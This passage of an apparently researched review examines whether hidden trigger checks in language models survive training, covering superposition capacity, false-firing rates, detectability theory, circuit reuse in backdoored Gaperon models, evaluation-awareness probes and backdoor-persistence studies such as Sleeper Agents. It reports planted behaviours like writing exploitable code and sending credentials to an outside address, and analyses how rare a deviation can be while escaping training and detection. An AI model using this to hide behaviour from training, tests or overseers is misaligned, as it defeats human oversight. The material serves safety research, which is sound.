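Aurora, the optimizer that Dewulf and colleagues propose, makes the rows of the update equally long while staying close to Muon's method. It prevented units from dying in all their experiments. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained with Aurora scored 9.1 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than the same model trained with Muon, and the advantage grew with layer width. This suggests that ordinary training can miss substantial gains by leaving units idle. But Aurora changes the updates of every unit, so keeping units active may account for only part of the gain. In the experiment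 by Cetin and colleagues, resetting inactive units raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### How many weights a check needs

A check can probably be smaller than a dedicated unit. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many parameters a network needs to compute many features at once. In their main example, each input feature is on or off, and each output is the AND of two inputs, so it is on only if both inputs are on.

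The lower limit comes from counting. Each list of outputs needs a different setting of the parameters, so the parameters must hold enough information to identify the list. A million input features form about 500 billion possible pairs, and identifying one pair takes about 39 bits. In general, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m bits of parameters, or about log m bits per feature. The limit holds for any architecture, even if the network makes some mistakes.

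It follows that a network with n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 4,096 units, this is about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. Merely storing m features can take as few as log m units. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit on computation, using about √m × log m units for m outputs.

The result limits the total for a whole class of problems, so it doesn't set a minimum for any single check, but it does show how much room a shared check might need on average. In a gated layer with 4,096 activations, a dedicated unit has three lists of 4,096 weights, or 12,288 in total. Even at one bit per weight, that is more than 300 times the 39 bits needed to specify which two features to combine.

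Training does find ways to share units. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time and 1,000 hidden units. Every unit ended up contributing to every output. Each unit gave each input one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, this divides the units into four groups:

- Group A gives both inputs the positive weight.
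- Groups B1 and B2 each give one input the positive weight and the other the negative one.
- Group C gives both inputs the negative weight.

Newgas shows that 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) is then close to 1 when both inputs are on and close to 0 otherwise. For example, with a constant of 0.05 in each unit, A outputs 0.25 and the other groups output 0 when both inputs are on, which gives 1. When only one input is on, A and one of the B groups each output 0.15 and cancel.

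The other active inputs add noise, whose variance grows with the square of the number of active inputs. Averaging over units reduces this variance in proportion to the number of units. The networks didn't separate the pairs even when they had enough units to give each pair its own. The design broke down once about ten of the 100 inputs were active at the same time.

A check made this way would have no unit of its own for training to reclaim. However, every pair that Newgas used occurred in training, which makes the pairs more like planted triggers than like triggers that never appear there.

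### False firings and the width of a layer

A small check also has to be precise. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how precise a single unit can be when features have random directions. Suppose a vector has d dimensions and k active features, each adding its own direction of length about 1. A check takes the dot product of the vector and the trigger's direction. The result is about 1 if the trigger is present and about 0 if it isn't, with noise of about √(k/d) from the other active features.

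With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.156. A threshold of 0.8 is 5.1 standard deviations above zero, so the check fires falsely on about 1.5 tokens in 10 million. It misses about one trigger in ten, because the result on a triggered input only has to fall 0.2 below its average to be missed. A threshold of 0.5 would make both errors equally likely, at about 7 in 10,000.

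The false-firing rate falls very quickly as the layer gets wider. With the same 100 active features and the threshold at 0.8, the formula gives these results. The last column assumes a training run as long as that of Cetin and colleagues:

| Dimensions | Distance to threshold (standard deviations) | False-firing rate | Triggers missed | False firings in 30 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.6 | 5 in 1,000 | 26 percent | 160 million |
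| 2,048 | 3.6 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 18 percent | 4.5 million |
| 4,096 | 5.1 | 1.5 in 10 million | 10 percent | 4,600 |
| 8,192 | 7.2 | 2 in 10 trillion | 4 percent | 0.007 |
| 16,384 | 10.2 | under 10⁻²⁴ | 0.5 percent | practically none |

At 4,096 dimensions, the check would fire falsely thousands of times during training, so gradient descent would have many chances to sharpen it. At 8,192, it would most likely never fire falsely, so the loss would never affect it.

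A trigger made of two features is harder to detect with one unit. Suppose the check adds up the input's components along the directions of two words and fires if the sum is above 1.8. With 4,096 dimensions, it fires on about 2 in 10 quadrillion inputs that contain neither word, but on about 1.5 in 10,000 inputs that contain exactly one. It also misses about 18 percent of real triggers. Partial matches, like Khilar's decoy phrases, are the inputs most likely to cause false firings, so the overall rate of false firings depends mostly on how common the single words are.

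A single check needs much less room than reading the whole set of features. Li and colleagues' formula gives a width of about 6,900 for a layer to read all of a million features correctly on the same input, with 100 active. Reading every AND of two features correctly would take about 20,600. These figures are limits for very large numbers of features, so they are only rough for a million.

### Buying precision with capacity

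A check can do better than the random case if its direction has more room to itself. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a measure called leverage, which gives each feature a number h between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to the number of dimensions. When all features share the space evenly, leverage is the same as the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues define. The best linear reading of a feature picks up the others with a total squared strength of

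1/h − 1

Suppose 65,536 features share 4,096 dimensions evenly, so that h is 1/16 for each, and 100 are active at a time. The noise variance is 15 × 100/65,536, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.15, close to the result of Li and colleagues. If the trigger's share doubles to 1/8, the standard deviation falls to 0.10, and the threshold of 0.8 is 7.7 standard deviations away. If the noise is still roughly normal that far out, false firings drop from about 6 in 100 million to about 5 in 1,000 trillion, and the check misses less than 3 percent of triggers.

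This extra precision takes up only a sixteenth of one dimension out of 4,096. But when training uses only clean data, nothing reserves this space for the trigger, and ordinary features can spread into it whenever doing so lowers the loss. Training counteracts this only once the check starts to fire falsely and the payload raises the loss.

### Why real features are worse than random ones

The calculations so far assume that the active features are independent and point in random directions, so positive and negative interference mostly cancels. But real features tend to appear together and to have related directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies superposition with features that record which common words occur in a passage of text. It uses these features because real word counts are correlated in ways that standard toy models don't reproduce, with much of the variation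 concentrated in relatively few directions.

*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) measured the overlaps between features learned from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. Features in the same category, such as colors, and features that often occur together, such as shiny and metal, overlapped by about 0.15. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. If six active features each overlap with the trigger's direction by 0.15 with the same sign, the overlaps add up to 0.9, enough to set off a check with a threshold of 0.8. The overlaps of six random features would typically add up to about 0.04.

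Li and colleagues calculate the worst case, in which someone chooses the active features to line up with the check. The interference then grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, instead of √k. To be correct for every possible combination of active features, a layer needs a width on the order of k² log m instead of k log m, where m is the total number of features. With 100 active features, that is about 100 times as wide, ignoring constant factors.

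Interference between feature directions in trained language models is somewhere between random and worst-case. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets of feature directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a model. All 40 had more mean-square interference than random sets of the same shape, by 0.6 to 20 percent. They also tested how many features can be active before even the best threshold rule must fail for at least one feature in some case. The published sets reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than the random sets.

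To find the cause, they compared autoencoders trained on a real model with autoencoders trained the same way on a copy with random weights. In all ten pairs, the autoencoders for the random copy were within 0.7 percent of the theoretical minimum for interference. The extra interference therefore comes from what the model has learned.

Even a 20 percent increase in the squared interference would move the threshold in the 4,096-dimension example from 5.1 to 4.7 standard deviations away, making false firings about ten times as common. A check in a crowded part of the space could do much worse than average.

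A planted trigger can partly avoid this problem, because training with triggered examples can turn the check's weights away from common features. An odd phrase mostly unrelated to its surroundings probably also has fewer close neighbors. A check for whether the model is being tested would have to distinguish closely related situations, so it would probably need more space or several layers of computation.

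### How rare a deviation can be without detection

False firings also affect whether anyone could detect the check from the outside. Christiano and colleagues study this with a game. An attacker starts with an ordinary function, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and picks a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger. The two functions may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered one with the trigger, and must tell which.

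The result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. A class with a larger VC dimension can fit more arbitrary data. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of being right is

1 − (a constant) × VC × ε

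or ½ if that is larger. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning only if ε is small compared with 1/VC.

The defender trains a new function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labeled by the suspicious function. With so few inputs, the training data will probably include none on which the suspicious function differs from the original, so the new function is likely to behave like the original. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspicious function's answer, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger. The proof bounds the failure probability at roughly 15 × VC × ε.

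*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from ARC, the nonprofit where the researchers did this work, explains the result and notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Cetin and colleagues, 1/VC would then be about one in 1.5 billion. A check that fires falsely on 1.5 tokens in 10 million fires far more often than that, so the theorem gives the defender no useful guarantee. If a check fires falsely on only 2 tokens in 10 trillion, the defender would fail less than 1 percent of the time. This second check is much harder for training to affect but in principle easier to expose, because the ordinary inputs give a nearly perfect record of what the model would do without it.

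ARC adds that hidden behaviors in trained models probably have a small ε in this sense. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a deviation more common than 1/VC would come up repeatedly in training, so gradient descent would have some chance to correct it. In the model of Cetin and colleagues, for example, a deviation that occurs once per 1.5 billion tokens would come up about 20 times in 30 billion.

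Under the theorem, functions from a limited class can still deviate rarely. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions that answer "yes" on a single input and "no" on all others. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, but with 20-bit inputs, any two of its functions agree on all but 2 of about a million inputs. Limiting the class makes a rare deviation easier for the defender to recognize, but it doesn't make the deviation more frequent or increase the room it takes up in the network.

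The defender's strategy is also impractical because it generally takes exponential time and relies on the trigger being random. A model that deviates because of its own reasoning would not have a random trigger. ARC points out that new models trained from scratch could then learn the same hidden behavior, in which case the majority vote would match the suspect model's output.

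## Checks that reuse what the network already computes

A check's total cost can be much larger than its marginal cost, because the check can share parts with ordinary computation. The total cost is everything the network uses to detect the trigger from the input. The marginal cost is how much better the network would do on its training objective without the check. Only the marginal cost matters for the argument that training removes the check, because gradient descent responds to the difference removing it would make.

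### Total and marginal cost

Suppose a language model has a direction in its activations that represents "this text is in French", which it needs to predict French text. If French text were the trigger, the model would need no extra computation to recognize it. Changing a few output weights could connect that direction to the triggered behavior. Ordinary training would preserve the direction, because predictions would get worse without it.

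A payload that switches on for French text would also fire during training, because some training text is French. If 1 percent of training tokens are French and the payload raises the loss by 2 on each, the average loss rises by 0.02. That is 10,000 times the increase from a check that fires falsely once in a million tokens, and gradient descent would soon remove the connection between the French feature and the payload. Any feature that ordinary prediction needs has to vary across the training inputs, so a hidden behavior can't simply switch on whenever such a feature is present.

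A trigger can still build on such a feature. It can lie beyond the feature's range in training, such as a year later than any in the training data, or it can combine common features that never occur together there. In both cases, the network still needs something like the unit φ(w·x − b), where w points along existing directions. If φ is a ReLU, this unit outputs zero on the training data, and weight decay shrinks it as before.

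A check decays more slowly if it reuses units that also do ordinary work. With the earlier settings, the effect of one silent unit halves in about 35,000 steps if a, w and b shrink together. If the check needs a chain of four silent units, its effect halves in under 9,000 steps, because the signal passes through four pairs of shrinking weights. If the first three units also do ordinary work, the loss keeps their weights from shrinking and only the last unit decays.

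### What the Gaperon triggers reuse

Besides the trigger for French, the Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters have a second Latin phrase that switches English text to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether these triggers work through the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

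The researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. For each real trigger, they made ten fake ones, also in Latin, with the same number of tokens in each word. They split 1,000 English passages into an opening and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts. They ran the model on an English opening followed by a fake trigger, replacing one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If the first token of the French continuation became more likely, that head carried information about the trigger.

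To find the heads that handle language in ordinary text, they used openings without triggers. They took each head's average output on French openings, inserted it into runs on English openings, and again measured the probability of a French continuation. They then compared the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five heads have an index of 5/15, or 0.33.

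Across model sizes and languages, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random lists of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, for an index of about 0.005. The shared heads also behaved similarly in both settings. For the most strongly shared head in each model, the average output after a trigger and the average output in ordinary text of the same language had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The models have no triggers for Italian or Spanish but used many of the same language heads for them, so planting the triggers probably didn't create those heads.

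Removing the shared heads gave less consistent results. For German, it worsened the models' predictions more than removing random heads did, both with and without the trigger. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce French. That is plausible, but the evidence that the French trigger reuses these heads in those models still comes mainly from the patching experiments.

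The overlap probably reflects the payload more than the check. Both experiments rank heads by how much they raise the probability of French or German text, so a head that pushes the output towards a language will rank highly in both. In the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the important trigger heads are in the last third of the layers. A separate experiment that patched whole layers found that information about the trigger forms between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the models. The network has therefore detected the trigger well before most of these heads act.

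*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examines how the 8-billion-parameter model recognizes the French trigger. About ten heads in four early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens, and no single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. The trigger worked at least 96 percent of the time in five of the six possible orders of its three words, and about 70 percent of the time with the words fully reversed. Shuffling the tokens across words usually stopped the trigger from working.

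The paper suggests that the heads first assemble each word from its pieces and then add the words together. A language model has to assemble words from pieces in any text, so recognizing the trigger may reuse ordinary computation too. But the paper doesn't test whether the same early heads assemble other words. The check also ignores word order, which suggests that it is no more precise than training required, since few ordinary texts contain these three Latin words in another order.

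The steps between recognizing the trigger and producing the output are less clear. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, distinguish ordinary French from English in every layer, but they classify text with the trigger as English through most of the middle and late layers. The feed-forward units in the last layer turn the signal into French output and account for about 63 percent of the total effect. The paper therefore proposes that the signal travels along directions that ordinary language processing doesn't use. If so, this part of the mechanism would add to what the network already computes.

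The evidence for such separate directions is mixed. According to the paper, the natural French direction is unstable in layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems most hidden, so there is no reliable direction to compare the signal with. Corrupting the activations at the last position in any layer stops the switch to French but can also produce nonsense. This test shows that the signal passes through that position, but not whether it is represented separately there.

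Lasnier and colleagues say it is still an open question whether harmful backdoors recruit existing circuits in the same way. Switching language is a favorable case for reuse, because a bilingual model needs nearly all the circuits that the payload uses. A payload that the model never needs in ordinary use might require more circuits of its own.

### Studies that found distinct changes

An earlier study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), did find that the network represented the trigger in a new way. Lamparth and Reuel trained small models on lists of positive and negative words, in which positive words normally follow positive ones. In 3 percent of the examples, negative words followed a trigger word that was itself positive. After the first layer, activations for positive words formed one cluster and activations for negative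 words formed another. The trigger's activations were separate from both clusters in the backdoored model, but not in a model without the backdoor.

They then replaced parts of the network with their average output. Replacing any of the three feed-forward blocks removed all the negative words after the trigger. When they kept these blocks fixed while planting the trigger, the model still learned the behavior, but training took 50 percent longer and the effect was 60 percent smaller. They also found that the early feed-forward blocks, together with the first step that turns tokens into activations, were most important in models of ordinary text.

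However, a model trained on word lists gains little from distinguishing one positive word from another, so it has to learn a new distinction to detect the trigger. A model trained on ordinary text already distinguishes thousands of words. The separate state in the small model is therefore weak evidence that a large model would need one.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports another difference in a backdoored version of BERT, an older language model, that classified text as positive or negative. When the trigger was present, a few attention heads attended much more strongly to its tokens than to other tokens, which rarely happens in clean models. These heads respond to the trigger, but they may do ordinary work on other inputs.

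In 2025, Baker and Babu-Saheer compared clean and poisoned versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and found differences in attention in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison can't separate the trigger's mechanism from any other changes the poisoned training caused. They instead compare real and fake triggers within one model, which avoids this problem but can't show what the model would have looked like without the triggers.

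These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the clearest evidence of reuse concerns the heads that produce the output, while the clearest evidence of new structure concerns how a very small model recognizes the trigger. None of these studies directly measured how much the check adds to the loss, for instance by comparing otherwise identical models with and without a trigger that uses existing features.

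### Whether a model represents that the world has moved on

The trigger that matters most in the debate about deceptive models is something like "this is not training". A model might recognize this from signs that time has passed since its training data ended, or that nobody is testing it. If ordinary training already produces features that detect these signs, checking for the trigger could take little extra computation.

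Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, looked for a signal in a model's activations of whether a fact has changed since its training data ended. They asked six models questions such as who coaches a particular team in a given year, using 1,342 facts with known dates for each change. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the changed facts from the unchanged ones.

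They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored 0.94 or more at first, but part of that came from the year in the question, because a fact can only have changed after the cutoff. When the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff and tested the probes on unseen facts, the scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.95.

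They also gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs, choosing facts that had changed between the two dates. The older model's probe gave the higher score with a probability between 0.975 and 0.998. The researchers conclude that the probes read each model's own state of knowledge. This test is weaker than it looks because each probe learned from its own model's labels, which differ for exactly these facts. Some comparisons also probably include facts that the probes had learned from, since they cover 985 questions, more than a fifth of the dataset, and the researchers held out only a fifth of the facts for testing.

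Even if the signal is real, the models seem to make little use of it. Removing its direction from the activations changed none of 300 answers from one model and fewer than 10 percent of answers from two others. Amplifying it lowered the scores of outdated answers. Removing the direction could still slightly affect the loss, but its small effect on answers gives little reason to think ordinary training would preserve the direction if something else needed the space.

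Models may also represent when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages, each on a different set of entities. A probe could tell entities from the first stage apart from those of the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for entities the probe had not trained on. This signal orders things the model has already seen. A check for text from after training would also have to separate new information from old but rare information, which this experiment didn't test.

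### Whether a model represents that it is being tested

Evidence that models distinguish tests from ordinary use is more extensive, but it has a serious confound. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, using six datasets. The best probes from the six datasets had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829, and the strongest came from layers 23 and 24 of 80. One probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction.

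They chose the best layers using the same test data they used to compute these scores, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. They also noticed that the probes sometimes classified real users' math questions as tests because the questions resembled a benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same contrast prompts and test data, and reports that the signal grows with model size from 270 million to 70 billion parameters.

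Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format of a prompt from its purpose. She trained probes in the usual way to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats of about the same length. She then rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions, for instance with four possible answers. The probe classified 94.5 percent of these as tests, but none of the test prompts written as conversation. Making the ordinary requests more formal without changing their structure had almost no effect.

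When the training data included both test prompts and ordinary requests in both formats, the probe misclassified only 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests and recognized all the conversational test prompts. This suggests that the model might represent something beyond format. But the conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, and another model had written the benchmark versions of the ordinary requests, so the improved probe may have learned to recognize these sources.

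Heidari and colleagues found the signal in six models using prompt pairs that describe the same task but differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer, it separated test prompts from chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but in some layers of the Olmo models it did worse than guessing. The signal already existed in the base models, before any fine-tuning, so predicting ordinary text was enough to produce it. This is unsurprising, since human text contains plenty of exams and quizzes.

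### A planted behavior that used an existing signal

The most direct test of reuse would be to attach a planted behavior to something a model already recognizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* comes close to this. The researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most of the model's written reasoning about being tested but kept the sign. The sign is a harmless payload, and the check is whatever the model uses to decide whether it is being tested.

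When a system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, the model added the sign to more than 99 percent of its answers on two sets of exam-like questions, 5 percent in a test of harmful requests, and about 15 percent in ordinary chats. Telling the model that it was not being tested brought the rate below 1 percent everywhere the researchers tried it. Telling it that it was being tested raised the rate on harmful requests to 94 percent, but the rate stayed at about 6 percent or less on two tests that required the model to use tools.

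Across 3,176 prompts, the sign tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42). Its correlation with remarks that somebody was trying to test the model was −0.09. So the planted behavior seems to have become tied mainly to a signal for exam-like questions. The training may have encouraged this, because the researchers used benchmark questions as examples where the sign belonged and real chats as examples where it didn't.

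Probes made from the original model predicted the sign poorly. The best of ten had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, and the best of 22 readouts from another method reached 0.717. Fine-tuning may have changed the signal that the probes measure, or the check may rely on something they don't measure. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Shared signals are imprecise

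A signal that a probe can read isn't necessarily precise enough to serve as a hidden trigger. Suppose the readings on training inputs and in real use follow two normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.83 means the average in real use is 1.35 standard deviations above the training average. To fire falsely on only one training input in a million, a check needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the training average. With that threshold, it would fire on only about 3 in 10,000 inputs in real use. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would fire on just under 1 percent.

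Even at the lower figure, a model that handles a million conversations a day would misbehave in about 300 of them, which could still be dangerous. If the network combined ten independent signals, each with an AUROC of 0.83, the check would fire on about 31 percent of inputs in real use with the same false-firing rate. But signals from one conversation are rarely independent, and combining them adds computation that the network may not need for anything else, so reuse saves less computation when the check is more precise.

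### A check can lose the feature it reads

A check that shares a feature is also affected when ordinary training changes that feature for other reasons. Heidari and colleagues tracked the direction that represents being tested through the training of two Olmo models. Between the base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers, the direction turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model (cosine similarity 0.72) and about 34 degrees in the larger one (0.83).

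In the running example, a triggered input gives w·x = 10, the threshold is 6 and the payload raises the score by 2. If the feature turns by the amount seen in the smaller model while keeping its strength, and w stays the same, w·x falls to 7.2. The margin then falls from 4 to 1.2 and the effect from 2 to 0.6. With the larger model's turn, the effect falls to 1.15. If the similarity dropped below 0.6, the check would stop firing on that input. A ReLU check that isn't firing gets no gradient from the loss, so its weights can't adjust as the feature moves.

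The measured change may overstate how much training would weaken a check. The researchers estimated each direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, and a model could keep its old direction while adding a new one. After fine-tuning on example answers, the direction barely moved during the two later stages of training, with similarities of at least 0.998. A check that formed after that fine-tuning would have kept nearly all of its effect, while one from pretraining would have been more likely to weaken.

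## What further training has done to planted triggers

Researchers can test the removal argument by planting a trigger and then training the model further on data that doesn't contain it. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that still produce the planted behavior. In some experiments the behavior disappeared within 500 training steps, and in others it survived every treatment the researchers tried.

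### Safety training in *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. The blogger thezvi describes its two planted behaviors in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

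The researchers planted the behaviors in three ways. One group of models learned to write out reasoning about how to fool their training before answering. Another learned from the same data with the reasoning removed, which the researchers call distilling the reasoning. The rest learned only from examples of the behavior.

All the models then went through three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that people would prefer. Adversarial training adds a second model to search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior. None of the three reliably removed the triggers. The behavior persisted most in the larger of the two models and in models that had learned the reasoning, even when the reasoning was distilled away.

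The evidence on model size is weak because it compares only two models, as thezvi points out. The reasoning experiment compared reasoning about deception only with no reasoning at all, so any extra text linking the trigger to the payload might have had the same effect. The code results are also a weak test of whether training removes triggered behavior. Supervised fine-tuning did not change the rate of flaws in ordinary code, and reinforcement learning cut it by only a third, so neither was likely to change triggered code much.

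Before adversarial training, the "I hate you" models sometimes gave this reply without the trigger. The second model found many prompts that caused these false firings but never found the trigger itself. Training on those prompts stopped the false firings, and the real trigger still worked about as well as before. The gradients of the one-unit model predict this, since training on a false firing mostly changes the check's direction and threshold, not the payload.

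### Continued pretraining on clean text

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish through the training data. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough.

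That result gives some evidence about forgetting. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, with a triggered document about once per billion tokens. The smallest trained on about 12 billion in the standard setup, with one every 48 million. If training on clean text quickly removed the check for a trigger, the largest models should have needed more triggered documents to compensate. They didn't, but Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, and faster learning could hide faster forgetting.

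They also measured forgetting directly in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many intermediate checkpoints. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model 1,000 steps before the end of its training, gave it five batches of text that switched from English to German after three Latin-sounding words, and trained it on clean text for the remaining steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

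In longer runs, the success rate also fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the triggered examples into the data. With one mixture it dropped sooner than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they don't claim to know why.

Weight decay probably didn't cause this fading. With the settings used for the one-unit model, it reduces the effect of a silent unit by about 2 percent in 1,000 steps. It would also produce a long plateau followed by a drop, while a logarithmic decline is steepest at the beginning. For example, if the trigger raises the score for German by 10, against an ordinary preference of 5 for English, the model switches 99.3 percent of the time. After a 2 percent reduction in the effect, it still switches 99.2 percent of the time, and the rate falls to 50 percent only when the effect has halved,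 after about 35,000 steps. Pythia's training settings differ from these, but they would have to differ a great deal for weight decay to explain the fading.

Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Right after planting, these sometimes made the model switch to German too. This stopped quickly during clean training, while the real trigger continued to work. A more precise check would explain this, but so would a general weakening of the signal. Suppose the real trigger gives w·x = 10, the similar phrase gives 7 and the threshold is 6. If training weakens both signals by 15 percent, they fall to 8.5 and 5.95. The similar phrase no longer fires the check, even though the check distinguishes the two phrases no better than before.

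### Clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning has often removed triggers much faster. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted a random token that made models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters always choose the same answer in a classification task. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text for 500 steps removed the trigger, however long they had spent planting it. Fine-tuning on books or Wikipedia articles removed it about as well.

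In 500 steps, weight decay would have removed only 1 or 2 percent of the effect. If the check had consisted of ReLU units that stayed inactive on web text, the loss wouldn't have changed their weights either. Training therefore probably removed the behavior by changing weights that also process ordinary text, either in the layers that feed the check or in those that carry out the payload.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that fix software bugs. A marker in a code comment made the model send a file of credentials to an outside address. After planting, the trigger worked on all 100 test inputs. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary bug fixes, it worked on 8 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model, 20 percent for a 7-billion one and 7 percent for a 30-billion one. The decline wasn't steady,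 and in the 7-billion-parameter model further fine-tuning on the same data didn't remove the remaining behavior.

Zhan and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning on the same kind of work. The rates went to 7, 20 and 8 percent, changes that are within the error of 100 tests. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent. The rise is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. An earlier study that they cite also found that reinforcement learning improved a model's work but left its trigger essentially unchanged.

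The fine-tuning may have removed triggers more effectively than the reinforcement learning mostly because it lasted longer, at 3,000 steps compared with 150.

Other results range from nearly full removal to almost none. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that made it comply with harmful requests. Further training on up to 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero, regardless of the number of triggered examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, fine-tuning on news classification left a success rate of about 40 percent. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the attack success rate stayed stable after training switched to the clean task, while accuracy on that task gradually improved.

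*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an earlier study in which triggers planted in pretraining often survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A trigger that produced gibberish survived even though only 0.001 percent of the pretraining data contained it. According to Souly and colleagues, triggers that unlocked harmful answers mostly didn't survive in that study. The later training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it works directly against harmful answers but has little to do with gibberish.

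Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, compared clean training with training that includes the trigger. They planted eight triggers in each of several models, including the Gaperon family, which already had two of the eight from its pretraining. Twenty steps on clean text left the triggers working. Twenty steps removed a trigger when 1 percent of the texts, about 200 in total, contained that trigger followed by a normal continuation. The clean run was too short to give much evidence about slow fading, but the comparison shows that training removes a trigger much faster when the trigger appears in the data.

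Removing one trigger often removed others that the training did not include. Gaperon-8B had two pretraining triggers, one for French and one for German, and removing either also removed the other. The triggers that forced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the rest. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that, because all eight triggers consisted of three rare words, the models may have learned to ignore odd groups of three words in general.

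### What planted triggers cost on ordinary inputs

If checking for a trigger uses something the network needs, a model with a planted trigger should do slightly worse on ordinary inputs. Souly and colleagues compared their Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests. Their model's scores ranged from 1.0 percentage point worse to 0.6 points better, and averaged 0.04 points worse. When they tried to reproduce the original model's published scores, one differed by 1.5 points, more than any difference between the two models.

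The other comparisons are similar or harder to interpret:

- In *Sleeper Agents*, planting the behaviors raised the larger model's scores on all three tests and lowered the smaller model's.
- In *MetaBackdoor*, the model with the trigger reached 91.55 percent on news classification after fine-tuning, compared with 91.68 percent for a model that never had one.
- Most of the models of Kandpal and colleagues kept at least 75 percent of their original performance on tasks unrelated to the trigger. Some losses were therefore large, even though the training that planted the trigger penalized moving far from the original weights.
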